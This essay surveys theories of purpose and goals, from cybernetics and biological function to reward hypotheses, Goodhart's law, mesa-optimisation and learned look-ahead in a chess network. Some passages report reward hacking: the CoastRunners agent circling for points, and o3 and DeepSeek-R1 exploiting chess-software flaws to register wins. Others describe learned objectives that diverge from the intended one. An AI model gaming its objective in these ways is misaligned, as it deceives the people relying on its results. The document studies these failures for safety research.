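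Three informal examples from Dennett show how the comparison works outside the grid. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. For a thermostat, "keep the room near the set temperature" and "heat when it is too cold" are about equally simple, so it is a borderline case. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plays at a high level even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So a system can count as an agent on this test without searching for anything as it runs.

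The triviality argument applies again if the list of goals includes "follow exactly this path", which fits perfectly but is long. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each goal by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a goal that takes 100 more bits to state starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight.

A harder problem is that a mechanical rule can imitate an agent. "Work out the shortest route to the magenta balloon and take the next step" is a rule for responding to inputs. If a rule can be any computer program, then describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, the length of a program that does the planning. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs for the time they take to run, which would distinguish the two descriptions. But this scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent.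 They suggest penalising long goals more heavily to compensate.

Identifying the goal is also difficult. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to identify an agent's goal if we don't know how irrational the agent is. A chess player who always loses might be trying to win and playing terribly, or trying to lose and playing brilliantly. Both explanations fit and are about equally simple. The triangle experiments avoid this problem by assuming that agents usually choose well and that their mistakes are random.

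Another approach is to ask what the system would do if its actions had different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. Suppose somebody rewires a house so that the thermostat's switch turns on the air conditioning instead of the heating. The thermostat keeps the switch closed as the room gets colder, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would soon turn the air conditioning off.

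### Purpose as feedback

In a 1943 essay, a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer proposed a definition of purpose based on correcting errors. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces this definition to wartime work by two of them on an anti-aircraft device that had to predict where a plane would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the essay became central to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

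*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) compares a gun with a target-seeking torpedo. People can use a gun for a purpose, but it works the same way when they fire it at random. The paper calls the torpedo intrinsically purposeful because it turns according to how far off target it is. This is negative feedback, in which an error causes a change that reduces the error. The paper doesn't count a clock as purposeful, because it doesn't move towards a final state, even though somebody designed it for a purpose.

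Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that steers towards a moving light may turn too far, correct too strongly, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

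Their definition avoids an old objection to teleology, that it requires a future event to cause a present one. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, but it extrapolates that position from movements it has already seen. The future position itself has no effect on the cat. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin defends a similar view of animals. He argues that organisms are collections of feedback systems that control what they perceive, and that ordinary chains of cause and effect don't describe such systems well.

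The 1943 definition is too narrow in one respect. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues list this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback. The definition also requires signals from the goal, but sometimes the goal isn't there. A cat may wait for an hour at a mouse hole after the mouse has left by another exit. The cat seems to be waiting for a mouse, yet no mouse is sending it signals. We could say that the cat compares what it sees with an internal representation of a mouse, but then purpose depends on what is inside the cat as well as on feedback.

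### What hearts are for

Biologists needed a way to talk about purposes without suggesting that anyone had planned them. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" for the goal-directedness of living things. He had noticed that biologists were willing to say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later defined a teleonomic process as one that owes its goal-directedness to a program, such as the one in an organism's DNA. He used "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end state only because of physical laws, such as a stone falling or hot iron cooling.

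Mayr's definition separates turtles from stones, but how it classifies other things depends on what counts as a program. He counted a clock, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had excluded, and the weight hidden in a loaded die. The person who loaded the die to land on six has a goal, but the die itself doesn't seem to have much of one.

Philosophers have tried to explain purpose through history instead. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but we have hearts because they pump, so only pumping is their function. Christopher Boorse objected with the example of a leaking gas hose in a laboratory. The leak persists because the gas knocks out anyone who comes to mend the hose, but nobody would call that the leak's function. Later versions, known as selected-effect theories, require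 a history of selection. Hearts today exist because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners to leave descendants. The leak has no such history, so it has no function under these theories.

This explains what failure is without appealing to a mind. A heart that doesn't pump is defective because hearts were selected for pumping, while a river that dries up isn't defective. A drawback is that functions then depend entirely on the past. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of you, its heart would pump as well as yours but would have no function. And even if the theory is right that hearts have a purpose because selection shaped them, it doesn't follow that selection itself has one.

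### What a problem is

In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, said that people face a problem when they want something and don't immediately know what to do to get it. On their account, the solver represents the present situation, the goal, and the available actions. Their program, the General Problem Solver, looked for a difference between the situation and the goal, and then for an action that would reduce it. They illustrated the method with a father who wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start, so he needs a new battery, and to get one he needs a garage.

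The best argument for this view is that it explains why some problems are hard. Simon described a game in which two players take turns choosing from the numbers 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Most people find it difficult. But if you write the numbers in a square so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the game is noughts and crosses:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
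| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

The rules and winning moves are the same and only the representation has changed, so a problem's difficulty depends on the solver as well as on the facts.

The objection is that some problems exist before anyone has noticed them. A woman with dangerously high blood pressure and no symptoms has a problem, although she isn't trying to solve it. Newell and Simon could reply that she wants to stay healthy, so she already has the goal that makes her blood pressure a problem. They couldn't say the same of a seedling in deep shade, which will die if it doesn't reach the light.

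The philosopher Karl Popper thought that the seedling has a problem. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he argued that all organisms are constantly solving problems, usually without being aware of them. He gave the process a general form:

problem → tentative solution → removal of errors → new problem

For Popper, the main difference between an amoeba and Einstein is that Einstein looked for mistakes in his own theories, whereas an amoeba may die of its mistakes. He also thought that people can be wrong about which problem they have solved. The astronomer Johannes Kepler set out to find the harmony of the world, but he solved the mathematical problem of how a planet moves around the Sun. If a scientist can solve a problem without having formulated it, the idea that an organism can do so is less strange.

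But Popper's view makes it very easy to invent problems after the fact. We could say the rock had the problem of staying in one piece and solved it for a million years by being hard. To exclude this, Popper needs a reason why it is worse for the seedling to die than for the rock to crumble. Selected-effect theory offers one, since the seedling's parts exist because they helped earlier plants survive and reproduce. If we accept that reason, a problem needs a standard of failure but doesn't need anybody to represent it.

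### Soap films and proteins

Soap films are a good test of both views. If you put pegs between two glass plates and dip the plates into soapy water, the film will usually connect the pegs with a short network. Finding the shortest network is the Steiner tree problem, which is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In *P=NP*, Bringsjord and Taylor argue that such a method must exist, because the film finds the shortest network in a moment and a computer can simulate the film without much extra time.

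The film does not always find the shortest network. Suppose four pegs mark the corners of a rectangle 5 cm wide and 4 cm high. A film that joins the left pair to the right pair by a horizontal bar has a length of 5 + 4√3, or about 11.93 cm. A film that joins the top pair to the bottom pair by a vertical bar has a length of 4 + 5√3, or about 12.66 cm. Both are local optima. To get from the longer network to the shorter, the film would first have to shrink the bar to a point and form a cross, which is even longer, at about 12.81 cm. So a film that starts in the longer network will normally stay there. Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* compares this to a rock in a mountain crevice, which could get lower by rolling up and over the edge but never does.

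Aaronson bought glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap to test whether a soap film would find the shortest network connecting three to seven pegs. With three or four pegs, it usually did. With more, it failed more often, and dipping the same pegs again could produce a completely different result. Some films contained triangles, which can't occur in a shortest network, and some didn't connect all the pegs. Others started out too long and slowly improved, which took around ten seconds even with four or five pegs.

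Some of these films failed to solve Aaronson's problem, but nothing went wrong for the films themselves. In the longer networks as well as the shortest, each part of the film pulled on its neighbours until the forces balanced. Newell and Simon would find no represented goal in the film, and Popper would not count it as an organism that could be worse off. When a film does form the shortest network, it solves a problem that belongs to the person who placed the pegs.

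Hassabis said that physics solves the problem of protein folding too, but this case is different. Aaronson thinks that proteins probably evolved to avoid getting stuck in local optima, because a protein that folded unpredictably would put its organism at a disadvantage. If an engineer designed a protein whose lowest-energy shape encoded the answer to a hard logic puzzle, we would have no reason to expect it to fold quickly or reliably. So natural proteins seem to fold well partly because of selection, and physics alone doesn't guarantee it. A misfolded protein still obeys the laws of physics, but it can seriously harm the animal, so if anything other than the biologists has a problem here, it is the organism.

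### A universe that balances its books

A more ambitious claim is about the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space. In the natural units of physics it is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹²³, but the known contributions to it are at least 10⁶⁰ times larger, so they must cancel almost perfectly. *Fast Optimization Algorithms and the Cosmological Constant* (Bao, Bousso and colleagues, 2017) studies a simplified model in which the constant is a sum of contributions from many fields. Each field can settle into either of two states, which contribute different amounts of energy, positive or negative. With about 407 fields or more, some combination will probably add up to a number as small as the one we observe.

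Finding such a combination is a version of number partitioning, which means splitting a list of numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible. For example, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 can be split into 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4, which both equal 15. This problem is NP-hard too. But if our universe were like the model, we could in principle measure the fields one by one and read off a combination that works. Bao and colleagues describe this as the answer to a hard problem "that Nature has already solved for us".

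In their explanation, the universe produces enormous numbers of regions with different combinations, and complex things such as observers can exist only where the constant is tiny, so this could happen without any calculation by nature. They compare it to a robot that makes one random guess at the answer and shoots you if the guess is wrong. If you are still alive, you have the answer very quickly.

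Bao and colleagues are uneasy about this. They propose that measurements should never give us the answer to a problem that the whole observable universe could not have computed, and they put its capacity at about 10¹²² basic steps. Trying the combinations one at a time would take several thousand times more. But better methods exist. One, the Karmarkar–Karp method, replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, which amounts to putting them in opposite piles, and then repeats:

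8, 7, 6, 5, 4 → 6, 5, 4, 1 → 4, 1, 1 → 3, 1 → 2

In this example, it misses the perfect split and ends with piles that differ by 2, but it is very fast and does extremely well on long lists of random numbers. Bao and colleagues used it in a model with about a billion fields to find a constant of around 10⁻¹²⁰ in under three hours on an ordinary workstation.

This shows that the problem is easier than it looked, but not that nature solved it in any ordinary sense. Bao and colleagues require only that some fast method exists, and it need not resemble anything that happened in the early universe. They also call the model a toy and know of no evidence that it follows from string theory, which motivates such models. The regions where the constant is large aren't failed attempts at anything. If a lottery sells a ticket for every possible number, somebody will hold the winning one without anyone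 having worked out which number would win.

### Four tests

These accounts suggest four tests, though none of their authors proposes them as a set. A process has a goal of its own to the extent that:

1. We can state the goal independently of the outcome.
2. The process compensates for disturbances.
3. The goal predicts what the process does better than a mechanical description does.
4. Something would count as failure for the process itself, and not only for people who use it or watch it.

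A process has a problem of its own when it has such a goal and something is in the way. The process doesn't have to represent the goal, because requiring that would exclude the seedling.

The rock fails every test. A soap film passes the first, since we can name the shortest network before dipping the plates, and the second, since it recovers from a gentle poke. It fails the third because the balance of forces predicts both the films that form the shortest network and those that don't. A thermostat passes the first two tests and roughly ties on the third. It fails the fourth because a freezing house is bad for the family, not for the thermostat. A hungry cat passes all four tests.

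The fourth test is the hardest to apply. If a process fails when it does something that stops it from continuing, then a candle flame qualifies. The flame keeps itself going by melting wax, drawing it up the wick and burning it. It also recovers from a light draught, and it goes out without wax. Selected-effect theory excludes the flame because no earlier flames were selected for drawing up wax, but it also excludes the copy of you from the swamp, which presumably has goals of its own.

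## How AI research turns tasks into objectives

AI researchers usually give a program its goal, so they rarely have to ask whether it has one. Someone who wants a program to read handwriting collects images of letters, labels each with the right answer, and looks for a method that makes fewer mistakes on them. This turns the task of reading handwriting into the objective of a low error rate on a particular set of images. If the field is a kind of optimisation, its objective functions come from choices like this one.

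### From missiles to rational agents

The mathematics came largely from two older fields. Operations research, which grew out of military planning in the Second World War, is the study of how to run something, such as a fleet of lorries, as cheaply as possible. Control theory is the study of how to steer a system, such as a missile, using as little fuel or time as possible. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) attributes AI's focus on optimisation to control theory in particular.

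Early AI relied on this mathematics less. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver had a goal to reach but no quantity to maximise, and in the expert systems that followed, people wrote down the knowledge by hand. According to *Optimisation Is Not What You Need* (Ibias, 2025), writing the rules took too much work, so researchers let programs learn from examples instead. Their preferred method was to minimise the error on those examples, which made the loss function standard.

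*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, became the standard textbook and defines AI as the study of rational agents. A rational agent chooses the action it expects to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. The designer chooses this objective, and can easily choose a bad one. If a robot vacuum cleaner scores points for the dirt it picks up, it can maximise its score by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and picking it up again.

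Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence itself this way. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), after collecting about 70 existing definitions, they propose that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, which can be anything a computer program could simulate that sends the agent observations and rewards. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. This total has an upper limit, so no environment can dominate the sum just because its rewards are larger. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> gives simpler environments more weight, and Σ adds up the results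 for every environment. If one game takes 10 bits to specify and another takes 13, a perfect score in the simpler game adds eight times as much to Υ(π).

According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest score on the universal intelligence measure, but the measure isn't suitable for testing real agents directly. One reason is that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every environment. Legg and Hutter also refused to include limits on computing resources, so an agent that needed a trillion years of calculation for each move wouldn't score any lower for it.

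The formula defines intelligence by reward, but it doesn't require an optimiser. It adds up the agent's rewards, whether the agent plans ahead or looks up every move in an enormous table. It also takes the goals as given, since every environment comes with its own rewards. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) considers definitions of this kind problematic. The formula gives an agent no credit for working out what is worth pursuing, which many people would count as part of intelligence.

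### Whether reward is enough

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. He proposed that we can think of whatever we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI if we accept both this hypothesis and the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

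*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the bolder proposal that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. Researchers usually gave each ability its own objective, such as recognising objects for perception or predicting the next word for language. According to McGill University course slides on the paper, this practice led to great progress in separate areas, but the pieces are hard to put together.

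The argument starts from the idea that earning a simple reward can require many abilities if the environment is rich enough. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, for example, has to tell a dirty plate from a clean one and remember where the plates go. When somebody mentions that six people are coming to dinner, it has to understand that there will be more dishes to wash.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complains that it rests on repeated assertion. The criticism is partly justified. Even Shah's twitching robot maximises some reward, so the thesis explains nothing until we specify the reward independently of the robot's behaviour. Cleanliness meets this condition, but it is then only a guess that a robot needs language to keep a kitchen clean, since the robot could also lock everyone out.

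The next step in the argument is that agents could learn all these abilities by trial and error. But even if the best possible policy uses language, training may never reach it. A robot that understands one word in fifty may keep the kitchen no cleaner than one that understands none, so learning the first few words earns it no extra reward. It may get stuck in a local optimum, such as wiping the same counter all day.

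Silver and colleagues conclude that powerful reinforcement-learning agents could be a solution to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The language models that followed are awkward evidence for this, because they got most of their breadth from predicting the next token, the kind of specialised objective the researchers hoped to replace. Reinforcement learning came afterwards, though it considerably improved the models' reasoning. A defender of the thesis could call prediction a form of reward too, with the reward based on the probability the model gave to the right token. But if every training score counts as a reward, the thesis amounts to little more than the claim that training needs a score.

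The argument also assumes that a single number can represent any goal an agent might have. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) reject this assumption for any general AI meant to do what people intend. Mathematicians can say fairly exactly when the assumption holds.

### What a reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learner who will maximise whatever reward she sets. Her reward must be Markov, meaning it can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. She may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of events. For each kind of definition, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

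Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. Suppose Bob is a robot that passes the front door and then the back door every night. Alice wants him to lock exactly one of them, no matter which, so that her son can get in late. Let the rewards be *a* for locking the front door, *b* for leaving it unlocked, *c* for locking the back door and *d* for leaving it unlocked.

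| Front door | Back door | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | open | *a* + *d* | yes |
| open | locked | *b* + *c* | yes |
| locked | locked | *a* + *c* | no |
| open | open | *b* + *d* | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Whatever numbers Alice chooses, the acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this, because it shrinks *c* and *d* by the same factor in every row.

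Alice can solve the problem by changing what counts as the state. If the state at the back door includes whether Bob locked the front door, she can reward him for doing the opposite of what he did there. The state could even include everything that has happened so far, and a reward could then express almost anything, as Shah's function of whole histories can. But Bob would rarely be in the same state twice, so he would have little to learn from.

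Tasks like this are common. Abel and colleagues simulated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random tasks for each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion rose when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. One natural example of such a task is to cross a grid in any direction without turning. Abel and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. They show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so Alice needs to know where Bob will be working.

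Bowling and colleagues take a more general approach. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles that lead to different histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
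- Independence: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

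The first four are the classical conditions of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function *u* over histories. We could then set the reward for each step to be the amount by which it raises the utility, but calculating this might require a complete memory of the past. The fifth condition removes that requirement, because it lets us write

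*u*(step, then history) = reward(step) + γ(step) × *u*(history)

Alice's task breaks the fifth condition. Leaving the back door open is better than locking it if Bob has just locked the front door, but worse if he has left the front door open. The factor γ can shrink a difference in value but can't reverse it.

Goals with limits can break the independence condition. Suppose a haulage firm wants the highest expected profit with expected emissions of at most 10 units a day. Plan A makes a profit of 5 with 10 units of emissions, and plan B makes 8 with 14 units. The firm chooses A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the firm follows its chosen plan or plan C, which makes 2 with 4 units. Choosing A now gives an average profit of 3.5 with 7 units. Choosing B gives 5 with 9 units, which is within the limit, so the firm switches to B.

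Risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose a random first step pays 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in the total enough, it should choose the payment it didn't get the first time, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the current step can't express this, but adding the first payment to the state solves the problem, as it did with the doors.

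Bowling and colleagues conclude that aims like the haulage firm's don't always fit their notion of a goal. A critic could just as well conclude that their notion is too narrow, because plenty of real firms have such aims. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the subject, says that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". This seems right, so the theorem can't settle whether the hypothesis is true until we decide which goals are reasonable.

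Completeness is also debatable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives the example of a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, which may have no common measure. If you liked them equally, an extra slice of toast would tip you towards breakfast, but if you can't compare them, it may not. A reward function has to put both on a single scale anyway. The paper argues for being clear about what a reward leaves out, not for abandoning rewards.

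They do want to stop treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution, and to study agents that keep adapting instead. Progress is usually measured against an optimal solution, and they leave open how to measure it when none exists. They add that the field has standard mathematical models of environments but no agreed model of an agent.

### When the number replaces the intention

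Even when a reward can express a goal, someone has to write that reward, and what they write may differ from what they wanted. An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle and collect points, and never finished the race. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

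Imagine a company that judges its support staff by how many tickets they close. As the manager raises the target, the results might look like this:

| Tickets closed per day | Share that solve the problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 19 |
| 30 | 90% | 27 |
| 40 | 70% | 28 |
| 60 | 30% | 18 |

Raising the target to 40 tickets helps customers, though each increase helps less than the last. Above 40, the staff can only keep up by sending stock replies, and the company solves fewer problems than it did with a target of 20. A manager who counts only closed tickets sees steady improvement throughout.

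Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training doesn't in general produce a model that satisfies even the objective as written. They call the contrary belief the objective satisfaction assumption. They split the shortfall into three parts:

model's loss − lowest possible loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

The losses here are averages over the situations in which the model will be used. Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every function. Estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample of situations. For example, a model trained to recognise insects in photographs taken among leaves may fail when they appear against a different background. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best weights.

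The optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues claim that none of the three errors can be. A model that fits its training examples less closely sometimes does better on new ones, which is one reason developers stop training early. Their conclusion still holds, because the total error can't be negative and will almost never be exactly zero.

It is a fairly weak conclusion, though. A navigation program whose routes are 1% longer than the shortest ones doesn't satisfy its objective either, and few drivers would notice. The insect example is more worrying, because the model has learned a different rule that happened to agree with the intended one on the training photographs. (Whether trained models seek reward at all is a further question.)

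Maier and colleagues then combine these errors with Goodhart's law. In the ticket example, the discrepancy between the score and what the company wanted grows from 1 to 3, then 12, then 42. They cite mathematical results suggesting that the effect of strong optimisation depends on whether extreme discrepancies are more common than extremely good outcomes. If they are, most of the highest-scoring candidates will exploit the measure, and raising the score further can do harm. They think this is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences have many aspects that a score omits and the discrepancy can grow in any of them. They therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

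This last step is less secure. The mathematical results cover only particular families of probability distributions, and Maier and colleagues accept that nobody can tell in advance which case applies. Not knowing this isn't evidence for the harmful case, and it makes the proposed limit hard to set, since a developer would need to know where the turning point is to stop just before it. The argument better supports checking a model by something other than the score it was trained on.

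### Values as targets

Schmer-Galunder's objection would remain even if the measure were perfect. She argues that the optimisation AI inherits is not a neutral tool, because treating values as targets already assumes an answer to the question of what values are. Many traditions, such as Confucian ethics, would not recognise that answer. She accepts that optimisation works well where "better" is unambiguous, as with a shorter route or a lower error rate.

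One of her examples is courage. Following Aristotle, she says that courage isn't the maximum of risk-taking but the right response to a real danger, so optimisation will overshoot. But an objective function needn't have its highest value at the extreme. We could score an action by

−(risk taken − risk warranted)²

which is highest when the two are equal. The difficulty is that somebody still has to determine how much risk each situation warrants, and that is most of what we admire in a courageous person's judgement.

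Gift exchange is another example. If you give a friend a present and she hands you one of equal value a minute later, she has turned the gift into a transaction. We could write an objective that rewards waiting three weeks, but a friend who waited for the score would miss the point in a different way. Schmer-Galunder is most persuasive when she says that choosing between ideas of a good life is a moral and political question, which a developer answers for other people by fixing one idea as the target.

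Engineers can reply that every method needs a criterion of success, since nobody can build a good bridge without knowing what would make one bad. Legg and Hutter similarly say in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences without an objective. Schmer-Galunder herself asks for metrics that are more appropriate, not just fewer.

Attempts to do without optimisation tend to support the reply. Ibias wants AI to move away from optimisation because networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones, and he offers a proof that they must. But the proof wrongly assumes that different weights always give different outputs. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. JEPA, one of the alternatives he recommends, still trains neural networks by minimising a prediction error.

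Still, a criterion of success can be a requirement to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. If a bridge has to carry 40 tonnes, the engineer can stop strengthening it once it does. Alice's set of acceptable policies is also this kind of criterion. We can turn such a criterion into an objective function that gives 1 to whatever passes and 0 to whatever fails, so it still defines an optimisation problem. But a bridge that carries 4,000 tonnes scores no higher than one that carries 40. A score with no upper limit keeps rewarding more of whatever it measures, including any errors in the measurement.

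### How laboratories specify behaviour in 2026

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long public documents that describe in ordinary English how the companies' models should behave. These leading AI laboratories don't try to put everything they want into one formula. A written principle, such as honesty about uncertainty, isn't an objective function, because it doesn't assign a number to each possible answer.

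To change the model's weights, the principle has to enter training in some other form. Developers can collect answers that follow it and train the model to imitate them, using the same loss as in pre-training. They can also have people or another model grade new answers against the principle, and use the grades as rewards. Maier and colleagues point out that a reward model learned from such feedback is only another proxy for what people want, with the same kinds of error as any other trained model.

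Grading also brings back the problem of exchange rates. Suppose a grader marks medical answers out of 10, with 4 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for clear language and 3 for advice on when to see a doctor. An answer with the wrong diagnosis but clear language and good advice gets 6, while one with only the right diagnosis gets 4. Whoever chose the points may not have intended that ranking.

Checkable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, avoid disputes about grading but are still subject to Goodhart's law. Even a win at chess is harder to check than it looks. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, told to beat a chess program, often exploited flaws in the software to register a win when the opponent was too strong to beat fairly.

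Within any one stage of training, written principles mostly change the score, and the model is still optimised against it. Developers can also use the principles without a score by putting them in the model's input, where they affect the answer but not the weights. Training as a whole is further from optimising a single objective, because a model goes through several stages whose objectives differ and partly conflict. The finished model therefore doesn't approximately maximise any single stated function.

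People also change the objectives during development. If users complain that a model flatters them, its developers may rewrite the grading instructions so that flattery loses points. The next round of training will optimise for the new score, but the developers used no formula to decide to take the complaints seriously.

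## Why a system made by optimisation need not optimise

A program can play noughts and crosses from a table that lists one move for each of the few thousand possible positions. Suppose its developer starts with random moves, changes one entry at a time, and keeps every change that makes the program lose fewer games, until it never loses. Making the table took a long search, but during a game the program only looks up the current position and plays the listed move, without comparing that move with any other.

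Another program looks through every possible continuation at each turn and picks a move that no reply can beat. The two programs could play the same games. But if the rules changed so that three in a row loses, the second program would play well again after a change to the one line that defines a win, while the table would keep making rows of three until the developer found new entries for it.

A trained neural network could work like either program, because weights can encode many kinds of calculation. We therefore have to find out whether it searches when it runs and, if so, what it searches for.

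### When training might produce a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. This definition depends on the system's algorithm, not its behaviour, so it excludes the table, bottle caps and most networks that classify images. The paper calls the training process the base optimiser and the score it uses the base objective. If the trained model also searches in this way, it is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective is the mesa-objective.

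The two objectives can differ because they may lead to the same behaviour in every situation that training covers. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for red things would earn as much reward as one that looks for doors. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the agent that looks for red things would go to the chair, and it might navigate there skilfully.

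Hubinger and colleagues expect internal search mainly where situations vary a lot. In their toy model, training has *P* bits of optimisation to spend on *N* situations that each need a different strategy. It can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building a search that supplies *x* bits in whatever situation comes up, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*

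Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, and building a search that supplies 10 bits in each situation uses 200 of them. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits if training builds no search and 80 + 10 = 90 if it does, so ready-made rules are better. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without the search and 8 + 10 = 18 with it, so the search is better. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. Still, it suggests why a table is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess, where most games soon reach a position nobody has seen before.

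A search can also be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in a very long maze may take up more space than a program that solves mazes, so a preference for simple models favours search even if training uses only one maze. A penalty on running time instead favours rules worked out in advance. Gradient descent must also reach the search routine in small steps, and it may never do so if a partly built routine doesn't improve performance.

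In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They also assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, although they acknowledged that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. Since then, researchers have looked inside several networks for evidence of search.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

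Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search written by people. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network takes in one position and gives a probability for each legal move. Even without the search, it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network doesn't, because those are more likely to require looking ahead. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers wanted to know whether the network represents the rook's move when it picks the knight's.

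To test this, they ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move. They then copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original one. Doing this at a middle layer for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) made the right first move much less likely. The average effect was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. No other square had nearly as large an effect, except the altered square and the one where the first move lands. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads information from a network's activity. It identified the third move's square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

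This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they mean by search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network processes alternative lines and looks up to seven moves ahead, though this varied a lot between positions.

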